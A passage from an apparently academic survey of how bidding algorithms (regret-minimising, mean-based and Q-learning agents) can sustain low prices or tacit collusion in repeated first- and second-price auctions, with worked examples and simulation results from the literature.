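Multiplying through by 2(1 − γ) gives m ≥ 2(m − 1)(1 − γ) + γ, or γ ≥ (m − 2)/(2m − 3). In a second-price auction, cheating earns m instead of m − 1, which raises the minimum γ to m/(2m − 1). The first-price rule is therefore very slightly easier to exploit this way, though both minimums approach 0.50 as the steps get smaller.

**Taking turns under the first-price rule.** When it is Anna's turn to win, she bids 0.10 and Ben bids 0.05. If Ben keeps to the scheme, he earns nothing now, 0.90 in the next auction, and 0.90 in every second auction after that. The cheat that is hardest to deter is matching Anna's bid. If he loses the tie, she pays 0.10 as usual and notices nothing, so he can go on as before. If he wins it, he earns 0.90 immediately and the punishment begins. He will therefore wait only if

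0.90 × γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 0.90 + 0.025 × γ/(1 − γ)

The minimum γ is 0.63. With very small steps, the profit during punishment disappears and the condition becomes γ + γ² ≥ 1, which gives 0.62. Taking turns requires more patience than sharing the minimum bid because Ben earns nothing when it is Anna's turn, whereas with sharing he would win half the time.

**Taking turns under the second-price rule.** Anna can now bid 0.95 on her turn without paying any more for it. Ben bids 0.05, so that is her price, and she earns 0.95. Ben can win only by matching her 0.95, which would earn him an average of 0.025. Anna would notice even if she won the tie, because her price would jump from 0.05 to 0.95. Ben would therefore be giving up 0.95 in every second auction for an average of 0.025 now and 0.025 in each later auction. He keeps to the scheme if

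0.95 × γ/(1 − γ²) ≥ 0.025/(1 − γ)

Multiplying by 1 − γ² leaves 0.95γ ≥ 0.025(1 + γ), so γ need only be 1/37, or about 0.03.

| Scheme | Rule | Bids | Price | Minimum γ | With m = 19 | Very small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid the minimum | First-price | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 | (m − 2)/(2m − 3) | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Both bid the minimum | Second-price | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 | m/(2m − 1) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
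| Taking turns | First-price | 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.10 | ½√((10m − 11)/(2m − 3)) − ½ | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Taking turns | Second-price | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 1/(2m − 1) | 0.03 | 0 |

Taking turns needs so little patience under the second-price rule because one very high bid and one very low bid are already almost an equilibrium of a single auction. The bidders only have to swap roles, so they hardly need the threat. Ben is slightly tempted to deviate because the highest allowed bid is 0.05 below the item's value. As the bid steps shrink, this gap shrinks too, and the minimum patience required falls to zero.

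An advertiser who enters thousands of auctions a day has almost no reason to prefer a profit in this auction to the same profit in the next one, so its discount factor from one auction to the next should be close to 1, far above every minimum in the table. The minimums are more useful for comparing how easily each scheme would break down, for example if the bidders expected to stop meeting soon.

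### What the bidders must see

Bidders can punish only the cheating they detect. When both bid the minimum, Ben loses half the auctions anyway, so he can't tell from one more loss whether Anna has raised her bid. In a first-price auction, he could tell from a published price, which would be 0.10 instead of 0.05. In a second-price auction, the price would still be 0.05, so he would need to see her bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz assume that both bids are visible in this scheme.

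Taking turns requires much less. If Ben loses on his turn, he knows Anna cheated. With only two bidders, each can tell who won from its own result, so a seller who hid the bids could not stop them from policing the scheme.

Outside bidders make turn-taking harder to enforce, because a ring member who loses on its own turn may have lost to a partner who cheated or to an outsider. In Marshall and Marx's analysis of repeated first-price auctions where the seller announces nothing, members cannot tell these cases apart, so to deter cheating they would sometimes have to punish each other when nobody had cheated. The seller would remove this problem by announcing the winner's name.

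The bidders also need to settle who goes first. Banchio and Skrzypacz acknowledge that, without talking, two bidders might struggle to agree on who takes the odd auctions and who takes the even ones. They suggest that both could bid the same way in the first auction, and the winner could then let the other win the second. *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* studies bidders who can tell one another apart only after someone has won. They cannot collude at all if their strategies never distinguish between bidders. But if their strategies can treat a past winner differently and everyone is patient enough, they can gain about as much as if they could tell one another apart from the start.

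### When values change or differ

Strict turn-taking wastes part of the gain from collusion when values are redrawn, because the item often goes to the bidder who values it less. With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, competition gives each bidder an average profit of 0.17 per auction. Taking turns at a price of zero gives each 0.25. They would earn 0.33 each if the bidder with the higher value always won for free, but they would have to know each other's values to arrange that.

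In *Bid rotation and collusion in repeated auctions*, Aoyagi (2003) designed a scheme that gets closer to this. Before each auction, both bidders report their values to a go-between, which tells the one with the higher report to bid the reserve price and the other to stay out. Making the higher report carries a risk that the go-between will then favour the other bidder for a fixed number of auctions, which discourages exaggeration. In first-price auctions with independent private values, sufficiently patient bidders earn strictly more this way than under any scheme that ignores past reports. The scheme works even if only the winner's identity is made public.

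Even without a go-between, bidders can do better than strict bid rotation. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz, 2001) studies bidders who do not communicate and receive only limited public information about each auction. They can beat bid rotation but cannot capture the full gain from collusion, although large cartels can come close. *Endogenous bid rotation in repeated auctions* (Rachmilevitch, 2013) constructs a scheme for two bidders that also beats strict rotation, with no communication, side payments or shared random signal.

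When bidders' values are fixed but unequal, the bidder with the higher value may earn more by competing than by taking turns. Suppose Anna's value is always 10 and Ben's is always 6. Under the second-price rule, Anna earns 4 per auction when they compete and an average of 5 when they take turns at a price of zero. Ben gains from taking turns too, since he earns nothing when they compete. If Ben's value were 4, Anna would earn 6 by competing and would refuse equal turns, though she might still agree to a scheme in which she won more often than Ben.

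### Would a learning algorithm find these schemes?

The calculations assume that a scheme is already in place and test whether either bidder would gain by leaving it. They do not explain how the bidders came to adopt it. Competitive bidding is also an equilibrium at every discount factor in the table, so the theory cannot predict which outcome a pair of learners would reach, or whether they would settle on one at all.

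The schemes also assume that bidders have a memory, which the plain Q-learners in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations lack. Those learners bid low under the first-price rule and competitively under the second-price rule, the opposite of what the minimums for taking turns would suggest. Banchio and Skrzypacz leave open what would happen if the algorithms remembered whether they had won the last auction, which is all two bidders would need to take turns.

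## Theorems on regret-minimising bidders

Researchers have proved where bids end up for some algorithms that do not plan ahead. Under the second-price rule, the outcome depends on whether the bidders' values stay fixed. When values are fixed, a bidder who keeps losing may never learn to bid its value, so the winner pays less than it would if everyone bid truthfully. The same kind of algorithm can learn to bid truthfully if values change from auction to auction.

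### Regret and multiplicative weights

An algorithm's regret is how much more the best single bid would have earned in the same auctions, against the same rival bids. Suppose Anna's software earned 300 over 1,000 auctions, and the best single bid would have earned 350. Its regret is 50, or 0.05 per auction. An algorithm is regret-minimising if its regret per auction shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows, whatever the rivals do.

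Follow the Leader, which always makes the bid with the best record so far, fails this test. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that every algorithm without randomness fails it, because an opponent who can predict the next bid can make that bid worthless every time. He also notes that Follow the Leader is related to Q-learning without memory.

The best-known method that passes is multiplicative weights. It gives each possible bid a weight and picks bids with probabilities proportional to their weights:

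weight = e^(η × total profit the bid would have earned so far)

The learning rate, η, sets how strongly past profits affect the choice of bid. Suppose the item is worth 1 to Anna in a first-price auction, her software can bid 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70, and Ben bids 0.40 in the first 100 auctions. Over those auctions, a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing, 0.50 a total of 50, and 0.70 a total of 30. At a learning rate of 0.05, the weights are 1, 12.2 and 4.5, so the software bids 0.50 with a probability of 69%. If Ben bids 0.40 in another 100 auctions, the probability rises to 88%.

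This version needs full feedback. Hartline proves that, with a suitable learning rate, its average regret is at most 2√(ln k ÷ n) for k possible bids, n auctions and profits between 0 and 1. With 19 possible bids and a million auctions, the bound is 0.0034 per auction. A variant called EXP3 works with own-result feedback.

Many of the theorems also require the algorithm to be mean-based, meaning that it almost never makes a bid whose average past profit is clearly below another's. The average includes what the bid would have earned in auctions where the algorithm bid something else. Formally, there is a threshold γ that shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows. Whenever one bid's average is more than γ below another's, the algorithm makes the worse bid with probability at most γ. Multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate is mean-based. At a rate of 0.001, a bid whose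 average is 0.01 below another's after a million auctions has a weight about 22,000 times smaller than the other bid's. Follow the Leader is also mean-based, though it does not minimise regret.

### Low bids that leave no regret

When all the bidders minimise regret, the long-run pattern of their bids approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no bidder could earn more by making one fixed bid in every auction while the others kept to the pattern. The bids can rise and fall together, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, where bidders choose independently, and this correlation makes low prices possible even under the first-price rule.

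Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, give an example with two first-price bidders who both value the item at 1. They always make the same bid as each other, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability. Each wins half the time, so each earns an average of

½ × (1 + 0.54 + 0.36 + 0.27) ÷ 4 = 0.271

The table shows what one of them would earn by making a fixed bid instead. It includes the four bids in the pattern and the bids one cent above them. Any other fixed bid would cost more than one of these without winning more often.

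| Fixed bid | Chance of winning | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 25% | 0.248 |
| 0.46 | 37.5% | 0.203 |
| 0.47 | 50% | 0.265 |
| 0.64 | 62.5% | 0.225 |
| 0.65 | 75% | 0.263 |
| 0.73 | 87.5% | 0.236 |
| 0.74 | 100% | 0.260 |

No fixed bid earns as much as 0.271, so neither bidder has any regret. The seller collects an average of 0.46 for an item worth 1 to each bidder. According to earlier work that Feng and colleagues cite, the seller in a first-price auction receives only 26% of the second-highest value in the worst coarse correlated equilibria.

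Low regret alone therefore does not guarantee competitive prices. But two independent algorithms seem unlikely to arrive at this pattern. Kolumbus and Nisan designed their agents to produce it. Each agent follows a schedule of bids fixed in advance, and switches to an ordinary regret-minimising algorithm if the other deviates. Two advertisers whose software contained the same schedule would look as if they had an agreement.

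Mean-based agents could not keep to the pattern. They judge each bid by its average payoff over all past auctions, and by that measure all four bids in the pattern do worse than a fixed bid of 0.47, so the agents would soon stop making them.

### Why the losing bidder stops learning

Kolumbus and Nisan's main result for the second-price rule concerns two bidders with fixed, unequal values who use multiplicative weights and never bid above their own values. In the long run, the bidder with the higher value always wins, but the average price stays below the lower value. In their simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, which can stand for Anna and Ben, Anna's software soon won nearly every auction, at an average price of about 0.27. She would have paid 0.50 if both had bid truthfully.

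The proof begins with Ben, whose bid of 0.50 is never worse than his lower bids. Its weight therefore never falls below theirs, and he bids 0.50 in at least a fixed share of auctions. Each time he does, Anna would have won at a profit with any bid above 0.50 and lost with any bid below it. Her weights therefore shift to the higher bids, and her chance of bidding 0.50 or less shrinks geometrically, so she makes only a limited number of these low bids over the whole run.

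Ben can learn only from those few auctions. In the others, every bid from 0 to 0.50 would have lost and earned him nothing, so his weights do not change. His software keeps choosing at random among these bids, with probabilities set early in the run.

A small example shows how little he learns. Suppose Ben can bid 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and his learning rate is 0.01. All six bids start with a weight of 1, so his average bid is 0.25. Anna bids 0.2 in the first 50 auctions and more than 0.5 after that. In those first 50 auctions, bids of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would each have earned Ben 0.3 per auction, so their weights rise to 1.16. A bid of 0.2 would have tied, so its weight rises to 1.08. The other two weights stay at 1. Ben's average bid is now 0.26, and it stays there however many auctions follow.

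Ben's software has almost no regret, because no fixed bid up to his value would have earned more than zero against Anna. This bid suppression involves no punishment, and Ben, whose low bids cause it, gains nothing from it. The seller's entire loss goes to Anna, who earns 0.73 per auction instead of 0.50.

Other algorithms produce the same result. Kolumbus and Nisan found it in simulations of Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to each bid's past performance before picking the best. They also found it in auctions that sell two advertising slots at once. They expect the loss to be smaller in real auctions, which have more advertisers and more variation in values, but say it is far from clear that the loss is small. A rough calculation supports the idea that more bidders reduce the loss. If every losing bidder has a value of 0.5 and is equally likely to bid any amount between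 0 and 0.5, the average price is 0.25 with one loser, 0.33 with two and 0.45 with ten.

The theorem requires unequal values. When two bidders value the item equally, neither is shut out in this way.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

An advertiser who uses bidding software usually tells it what the item is worth and lets it choose the bids. Kolumbus and Nisan show that in a second-price auction, telling the software the true value is not as safe as bidding that value directly, which is weakly dominant.

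Suppose Ben's value is 0.5 again, and his rival is now Dan, whose value is 0.4. If both tell their agents the truth, Dan's agent always loses and he earns nothing. If Dan claims a value of 1, his agent behaves exactly as Anna's did. It wins nearly every time at an average price of about 0.27, which leaves Dan a profit of about 0.13 per auction. The item now goes to the bidder who values it less, so the lie reduces efficiency as well as revenue.

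Dan does even better if he exaggerates more. The higher the value he reports, the less often his agent bids low early on, and the less Ben's agent learns. The average price then approaches half of Ben's reported value. Dan gains from exaggerating as long as that price is below his own value. Ben could exaggerate too, and if both did, the winner might pay more than the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria in this game between users and no obvious way to predict which one they would reach.

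### First-price auctions among mean-based agents

The seller earns more from the same kind of agent under the first-price rule. When Ben bids low, Anna's software can save her money by bidding low too, because she pays her own bid. Her lower bids give Ben's software chances to win, from which it learns to bid higher. Under the second-price rule, a high bid costs Anna nothing extra, so her software can keep bidding high and prevent Ben's from learning to do the same.

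Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based, regret-minimising agents settle into a stable long-run pattern in a first-price auction, the bidder with the higher value wins almost every time and pays close to the lower value. In their simulations, the price settled near 0.5 when the values were 1 and 0.5, and approached 1 very slowly when both values were 1. Users also have no long-run incentive to misreport their values to these agents, because they face the price that truthful bidding would produce in a second-price auction. The agents do not reach that price in the second-price auction itself.

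*Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the result to auctions with a reserve price, where the winning bid converges to the reserve price or the second-highest value, whichever is larger.

These theorems assume that the bids converge. In *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2023) study bidders with fixed values who bid in whole numbers below their value. They show that whether the bids converge depends on how many bidders share the highest value.

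**Two bidders with the highest value.** Suppose Anna and Ben both value the item at 10, and so far Ben has bid 0 in 20% of auctions and 1 in another 20%. A bid of 0 would have earned Anna an average of 1.0, because it wins only when Ben also bids 0 and she wins the tie. A bid of 1 would have earned her

9 × (0.20 + 0.10) = 2.7

Her software therefore stops bidding 0, and so does Ben's. Once neither bids 0, a bid of 2 beats a bid of 1 by the same reasoning, and so on up the scale. The process can stop at 8, because if both bid 8, each earns an average of 1, and a bidder who raised to 9 would also earn 1. Deng and colleagues prove that the two bidders end up either both bidding 8 in almost every auction or both bidding 9 in almost every auction, and the outcome can differ between runs of the same algorithm.

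When three or more bidders value the item at 10, they all end up bidding 9. Suppose Cara also values it at 10 and all three bid 8. Each wins a third of the time and earns 0.67 on average, whereas a bid of 9 would earn 1.

When only one bidder has the highest value, the bids may never settle. In one example, Anna's value is 10, Ben's and Cara's are both 7, and all three use Follow the Leader. Anna bids 7 every time, while Ben and Cara cycle through bids of 6 and 1, then 1 and 6, then 1 and 1. These bids are not an equilibrium, because Anna could have won every third auction with a bid of 2. She doesn't switch because always bidding 2 would earn her an average of 2.67, while bidding 7 earns 3. The seller still collects the competitive price of 7 every time. Deng and colleagues also found that bids failed to settle in simulations of multiplicative weights.

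Requiring the algorithm to have low swap regret, which is stricter than requiring low ordinary regret, also guarantees first-price revenue. Swap regret measures how much a bidder could have gained by replacing every instance of each bid with another bid, chosen separately for each. In the four-bid pattern, a bidder who replaced 0.46 with 0.47 would have won all of those auctions instead of half, and earned 0.53 per auction instead of an average of 0.27. The pattern therefore has a great deal of swap regret, even though it has no ordinary regret.

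*Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* shows that if all bidders keep swap regret low, average revenue comes close to the second-highest value, whether or not the bids converge. For bids in steps of 1/k, the shortfall is at most 3/k plus an error, ε, that shrinks over time. The number of auctions needed to reach a given ε grows with k⁵/ε². With steps of 0.05 and an error of 0.1, k⁵/ε² is 320 million, before constant factors. In the paper's experiments, revenue converged faster than the bound guarantees.

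### When values change

Feng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about second-price auctions. They prove that mean-based bidders learn to bid truthfully with probability arbitrarily close to 1. But they change two assumptions: each bidder has a new value in every auction and starts with a long phase of random bids. Each algorithm also keeps separate records for each value its bidder might have.

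When values are redrawn for each auction, bidders keep getting evidence that bidding below their value is worse than bidding truthfully. Suppose Ben's value is 0.5 and Anna bids truthfully, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A bid of 0.3 then costs Ben 0.02 per auction on average, because he misses a profitable purchase whenever Anna's value is between 0.3 and 0.5. The same bid cost him nothing when Anna's value was always 1.

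The proof must also show that truthful bidding stays ahead while bidders are still learning. During the random phase, rivals make every possible bid, so each bidder's truthful bid builds up a lead in total payoff over the alternatives. This lead never shrinks, because truthful bidding is weakly dominant. By the end of the phase, it is large enough for a mean-based algorithm to bid truthfully almost every time. Rivals' bids then vary as much as their values do, so the lead keeps growing. The theorem assumes that every possible value has some minimum chance of being the highest among a bidder's rivals, because otherwise some low bids might never earn less than the truthful bid.

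For two bidders and ten equally likely values, the guarantee's formula requires a random phase of about 7.7 million bids from each bidder to bring the chance of failure down to 1%. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, bids converged much sooner than the theory predicts. Feng and colleagues also prove that in a first-price auction, two bidders with evenly spread values learn to bid about half their value, the standard equilibrium.

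Researchers disagree about which of the two changes matters more. Kolumbus and Nisan stress the random phase, which gives the weaker bidder time to learn before the stronger one shuts it out. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to the redrawn values. Redrawn values seem more important in the long run, because they supply new evidence in every auction, while a random phase supplies only a fixed amount. A random phase could still be enough in a short run of auctions if the losing bidder learned quickly from it.

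### Learning rates and random sales

Aggarwal and colleagues return to fixed values and show that the speed of learning matters. Anna's software needs a number of auctions proportional to 1/η to learn to outbid Ben, where η is her own learning rate. During that time, Ben's truthful bid builds up a lead of about c/η over a lower bid, where c depends on the values and the possible bids. His software multiplies this lead by his own learning rate. The weight of his truthful bid relative to the lower one is therefore about

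e^(c × Ben's rate ÷ Anna's rate)

If the two rates are similar, this number is modest and Ben continues to underbid. If his rate is far higher, the truthful bid gains most of the weight before Anna shuts him out. In the earlier example with 50 informative auctions, Ben's winning bids ended with 1.16 times the weight of a bid of zero. With a learning rate 40 times as high, the ratio would have been about 400.

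The formal theorem concerns very long runs. Ben becomes truthful if the ratio of his learning rate to Anna's grows without limit as the run gets longer. If the ratio stays below a fixed bound, as it does when he always learns twice as fast as Anna, he keeps making every bid from zero up to his value with some probability. When users choose their learning rates before they know who will have the higher value, the loser fails to become truthful at least half the time.

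Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, as long as the winner makes a profit, this failure affects every truthful auction that picks the winner without randomness, not just the second-price auction. When bidders' values are uniformly distributed, a second-price auction still earns less from these learners than from truthful bidders at almost any reserve price.

The remedy they propose is to add some randomness to the sale, so that a truthful bid earns strictly more than any other bid, whatever the rival does. Their example is the "staircase" auction. The seller picks one of the two bidders at random, ignoring the bids, and that bidder gets the item with a probability equal to their bid. The payment rule that makes this truthful is equivalent to offering the chosen bidder a random price between 0 and 1, which they accept if it is no higher than their bid. A bidder with value v who bids b earns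 an average of

v × b/2 − b²/4

This is highest when b equals v. With a value of 0.5, Ben earns 0.0625 by bidding truthfully, 0.060 by bidding 0.4, and nothing by bidding 0. Anna's bid does not affect these earnings, so she can no longer stop him from learning.

The seller only needs to mix a little of this auction into a second-price auction to make truthful bidding strictly best, and mean-based bidders then become truthful in the long run. If the seller used the staircase rule in 1% of auctions, truthful bids of 1 and 0.5 would bring in 0.498 on average, which is almost the full 0.50 and much more than 0.27. The change also removes the users' reason to lie to their agents, apart from a gain that vanishes over time. The drawback is that the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less, or to nobody.

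But a small amount of randomness works slowly. Suppose Ben's learning rate is 0.001, a typical choice for a run of a million auctions. If the seller used only the staircase rule, the weight of Ben's 0.4 bid would take 400,000 auctions to fall by a factor of 2.7 relative to his truthful bid. If the seller used the rule in 1% of auctions, it would take 40 million.

A seller who uses the same rule throughout must therefore choose between slow learning and too many random sales. Aggarwal and colleagues calculate how the total revenue loss, compared with truthful second-price bidding, grows with the number of auctions, T. With one rule throughout, the loss grows at least as fast as T^¾. If the seller starts with a randomised auction and later switches to the ordinary second-price rule, it grows only about as fast as √T. For a million auctions, these expressions are about 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring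 constants that depend on the number of possible bids. The seller must decide in advance when to switch, because bidders could otherwise gain by influencing the date.

### Paying the loser to bid zero

A losing bidder who is indifferent between bids can also be bribed with a small payment. Kolumbus and colleagues show how one user can exploit this without the other's agreement. Suppose Anna's value is 1 and Ben's is 0.5 in a second-price auction. Anna instructs her agent to pay Ben's agent 0.01 whenever Ben's agent bids zero. She also commits her agent to making a very large payment whenever it bids anything other than 1, so it learns always to bid 1. Ben's agent can't win at a profit, and it earns 0.01 by bidding zero but nothing from any other losing bid, so it learns to bid zero. Anna earns 0.99, Ben earns 0.01, and the seller gets nothing except in the early auctions.

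This works for any regret-minimising agents and any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ. Neither user can gain more than a trivial amount by changing their payments, so the arrangement is close to an equilibrium. Having no payments is not stable, because Anna would always want to start paying.

Payments between agents can also sharply reduce the seller's revenue in a first-price auction. Anna's best offer in such a scheme is to pay Ben half his value, 0.25, whenever he bids zero. Both agents then vary their bids between 0 and 0.25, and Ben wins about 18% of the time. According to Kolumbus and colleagues' formulas, Anna earns 0.56 per auction instead of 0.50, and Ben earns 0.25 instead of nothing. The seller's average revenue falls from 0.50 to about 0.10. Kolumbus and colleagues write that nobody before them had described a natural process that led learning agents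 to low-revenue outcomes in first-price auctions.

### Do learners drop dominated bids?

Multiplicative weights does not satisfy the mean-based condition if its learning rate falls over time, as it does in many applications, and no algorithm that minimises swap regret satisfies the condition. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proposes a weaker condition that all of these algorithms meet. A domination-avoiding agent only has to stop taking actions that have done strictly worse than some single alternative in nearly every past round.

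They prove that such agents learn to avoid strictly dominated actions in any finite game. Once those actions are gone, others may become strictly dominated, and the agents learn to avoid those too. In the standard simulated pricing market, this process leaves only prices close to the competitive one. Q-learning that gives weight to future profits falls outside this class because it may accept lower profit now for higher profits later.

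The theorem does not stop Ben from underbidding in a second-price auction. This is an inference from Nisan and Zerah's definitions, not one of their results. Suppose Anna's value is 1 and Ben can bid 0 or 0.5. Whenever Anna bids above 0.5, Ben earns zero with either bid. The definition requires the worse bid to do *strictly* worse in nearly every auction, but here the two bids nearly always earn the same. An agent that bids 0 forever can therefore be domination-avoiding.

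Repeated elimination does not help. All of Anna's bids above 0.5 win at the same price, and none of her other bids ever earns more, so elimination never removes them. As long as they remain, none of Ben's bids up to 0.5 is strictly dominated. His low bids are only weakly dominated, which the theorem does not cover.

The same reasoning gives a different answer for Banchio and Skrzypacz's market, where both bidders value the item at 1 and can bid from 0.05 to 0.95. Under the second-price rule, a bid of 0.95 always wins or ties, so it always earns a profit. A bid of 0.05 earns less against every possible rival bid, so it is strictly dominated. Once both bidders have dropped 0.05, a bid of 0.10 is strictly dominated for the same reason, and so on until only 0.95 is left. The low bids are eliminated because the bidders' values are equal and the highest allowed bid is below them, so neither bidder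 is ever certain to lose.

Under the first-price rule, no bid in that market is strictly dominated. Any two bids below 0.95 both earn zero against a rival who bids 0.95, and a bid of 0.95 earns too little against a low-bidding rival to dominate any lower bid. Nisan and Zerah's theorem therefore rules out no bids. Deng and colleagues' result for two equal bidders still applies to mean-based algorithms, and it implies that they end up bidding 0.90 or 0.95. In this market, mean-based bidders should end up close to the competitive price under either rule.

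## Simulations of Q-learning bidders under both rules

Q-learners behave very differently from mean-based bidders in the market where both bidders value the item at 1. When Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated them, the seller collected an average of 0.95 per auction under the second-price rule but 0.24 under the first-price rule. Mean-based bidders should end up bidding 0.90 or 0.95 under either rule. Later researchers have reproduced the gap between the two rules, but have also found settings where it disappears.

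### The result

The two algorithms choose among the same 19 bids as before. Each receives only its own result as feedback and has no memory of past auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz set the learning rate at 0.05 and the discount factor at 0.99. For each rule, they ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, and counted a run as settled if neither algorithm's preferred bid changed during the last 1,000 auctions. Nearly every run settled, and they discarded the rest.

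Second-price bidders always settled at 0.95. In every run, the two first-price bidders settled on the same bid, but that bid varied a lot between runs. Unequal bids could not last, because the lower bidder would earn nothing and eventually discover that a higher bid earns something.

The punishment schemes from the theory of repeated auctions cannot explain the gap, because algorithms without a memory cannot carry them out.

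Perhaps the first-price bidders simply stopped looking for better bids. In the main simulations, the probability of a random bid starts at 0.025 and shrinks according to

ε = 0.025 × e^(−0.0002t)

where t is the number of auctions so far. Over a million auctions, this adds up to about 125 random bids per bidder, nearly all of them in the first 20,000 auctions. A pair that reached a low bid by then would have little chance of finding out that a higher one paid more.

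To check this, Banchio and Skrzypacz held ε at 0.001 and ran the auctions for 100 million rounds. The second-price bidders still spent most of their time at 0.95. The first-price bidders still bid low, but kept moving between several pairs of bids. In their later survey, they prefer this version, partly because software in a changing market should never stop exploring. These long runs are better evidence than the shorter ones that low bids can last, although Banchio and Skrzypacz show only one for each rule.

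### Three explanations that fell short

The second-price auction has a dominant bid and the first-price auction doesn't, so the obvious explanation is that Q-learners are good at finding dominant bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested it with auctions in which the winner pays a mix of the two bids:

price = (2 − α) × winning bid + (α − 1) × losing bid

Setting α to 1 gives the first-price rule, and setting it to 2 gives the second-price rule. If the bids are 0.60 and 0.30, the winner pays 0.45 when α is 1.5 and 0.33 when it is 1.9. At any α between 1 and 2, the best reply to a rival's bid below 0.95 is to bid one step higher, so no bid is dominant. The Q-learners did not need a dominant bid to compete. They always ended at competitive bids when α was close to 2, and did so gradually less often as α fell towards 1.

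Banchio and Skrzypacz conclude that strategic simplicity is not the main reason for the gap. Their test supports only the narrower conclusion that competition doesn't require a dominant bid. Many of these mixed auctions are still simple in another way, because bidders can discard bad bids one at a time, and that may help competition. When α is 1.5, a bid of 0.95 earns more than a bid of 0.05 whatever the rival bids. Against a rival who bids 0.05, for example, it earns 0.50 instead of 0.475. Once both bidders have dropped 0.05, a bid of 0.95 also earns more than 0.10 whatever the rival bids, and so on until only 0.95 is left. By the payment formula, this works for any α above about 1.47.

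Another possible explanation is that a first-price bidder has fewer chances to find a more profitable bid. Suppose both bidders bid 0.35, so each earns 0.325 on average. Under the second-price rule, a bidder who switched to any of the 12 higher bids would earn 0.65. Under the first-price rule, only the six bids from 0.40 to 0.65 would earn more than 0.325. A bidder who tried 0.80 would earn 0.20, and might learn not to bid higher.

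A test of this idea let the algorithms explore only one step above or below their current bid. Under either rule, exactly one of those two bids is then an improvement. The results of 100 simulations barely differed from the earlier ones. Second-price bidders reached 0.95 slightly less often, and first-price bidders bid slightly lower.

Another possibility is that second-price bidders would stay at a low bid but rarely find one. To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz started both algorithms at bids of 0.40. With enough exploration, second-price bidders climbed back to competitive bids, while first-price bidders continued to bid low, though not always at 0.40. The example they show used an initial ε of 0.25, ten times the usual rate. With too little exploration, the algorithms never left their starting bids. The second-price rule therefore dislodged low bids only when the bidders explored enough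 to learn that higher bids earned more.

### Why a first-price winner trims its bid

Banchio and Skrzypacz favour an explanation based on what happens after two bidders stop making the same bid. In an example from their conference poster, two bidders, here called Anna and Ben, have both been bidding 0.30 when Anna moves up to 0.60. As long as Ben stays at 0.30, Anna wins with any bid above 0.30, and her profit is as follows:

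| Anna's bid | Profit under the first-price rule | Profit under the second-price rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Under both rules, Ben now loses every auction and has a reason to bid higher. Under the first-price rule, Anna also has a reason to bid lower, because she could win with 0.35 and keep an extra 0.25. As Ben raises his bid and Anna lowers hers, the two bids are likely to meet below 0.60.

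Under the second-price rule, Anna gains nothing by lowering her bid, so Ben has to raise his to 0.60 or higher. If he bids 0.80, Anna loses and has to raise hers in turn. The winner never has a reason to bid less, so the bids tend to rise until both reach 0.95.

The same difference makes it easier for first-price bidders to move down from high bids. Suppose both bidders are at 0.95 and Ben's software starts trying 0.50. Under the first-price rule, Anna could follow him down to 0.55 and earn 0.45 instead of 0.05. Under the second-price rule, she already earns 0.50 by bidding 0.95, and a lower winning bid would earn her no more.

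If this explanation is right, second-price bidders should also bid low when something else pulls their bids down. Banchio and Skrzypacz added such a pull once the algorithms had reached a steady state. With a probability that started at 62% and then declined, each algorithm made the lowest bid whose estimate was within 0.3 of its highest estimate. (Estimates can be as large as 35, the value of sharing the wins at a bid of 0.30.) Bids then tended to end up below the competitive level under both rules, though the patterns were not identical.

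This shows that a downward pull is enough to produce low bids in a second-price auction. It is weaker evidence that trimming causes the low bids in a first-price auction, because the artificial pull acts on both bidders at all times, while the incentive to trim acts only on the winning bidder. Banchio and Skrzypacz call the result "highly suggestive".

### From 0.30 to 0.35 and back

Trimming explains why first-price bidders tend to meet at low bids, but one of them can always gain by bidding one step higher. Following the estimates through one cycle shows why this doesn't push the bids steadily upwards.

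**Both bidders start at 0.30.** If this goes on for long enough, each algorithm's estimate for the bid approaches 35.

Occasionally, Anna's software bids 0.35 at random and wins. That result counts as 0.65 now plus 0.99 × 35 for the future, or 35.30 in total. If her estimate for 0.35 started at 32.5, which is what that bid is worth when both bidders make it, it would take about 44 random tries for the estimate to pass 35. With one random bid per thousand auctions, spread over 19 possible bids, that is more than 800,000 auctions. A run of lost ties at 0.30 could make her switch sooner by lowering her estimate for that bid. The bidders can therefore stay at one bid for a very long time even though a bid one step higher would be better.

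**Ben starts losing.** Once Anna switches to 0.35, Ben earns nothing by bidding 0.30. Each loss lowers his estimate for that bid by only 0.05%, so the estimate takes about 150 losses to fall from 35 to 32.5. By then, his estimates for other bids may be at least as high, and he starts trying them. If he bids less than 0.35, he keeps losing. If he bids more, he wins and Anna has to search instead. If he bids exactly 0.35, they share the wins again.

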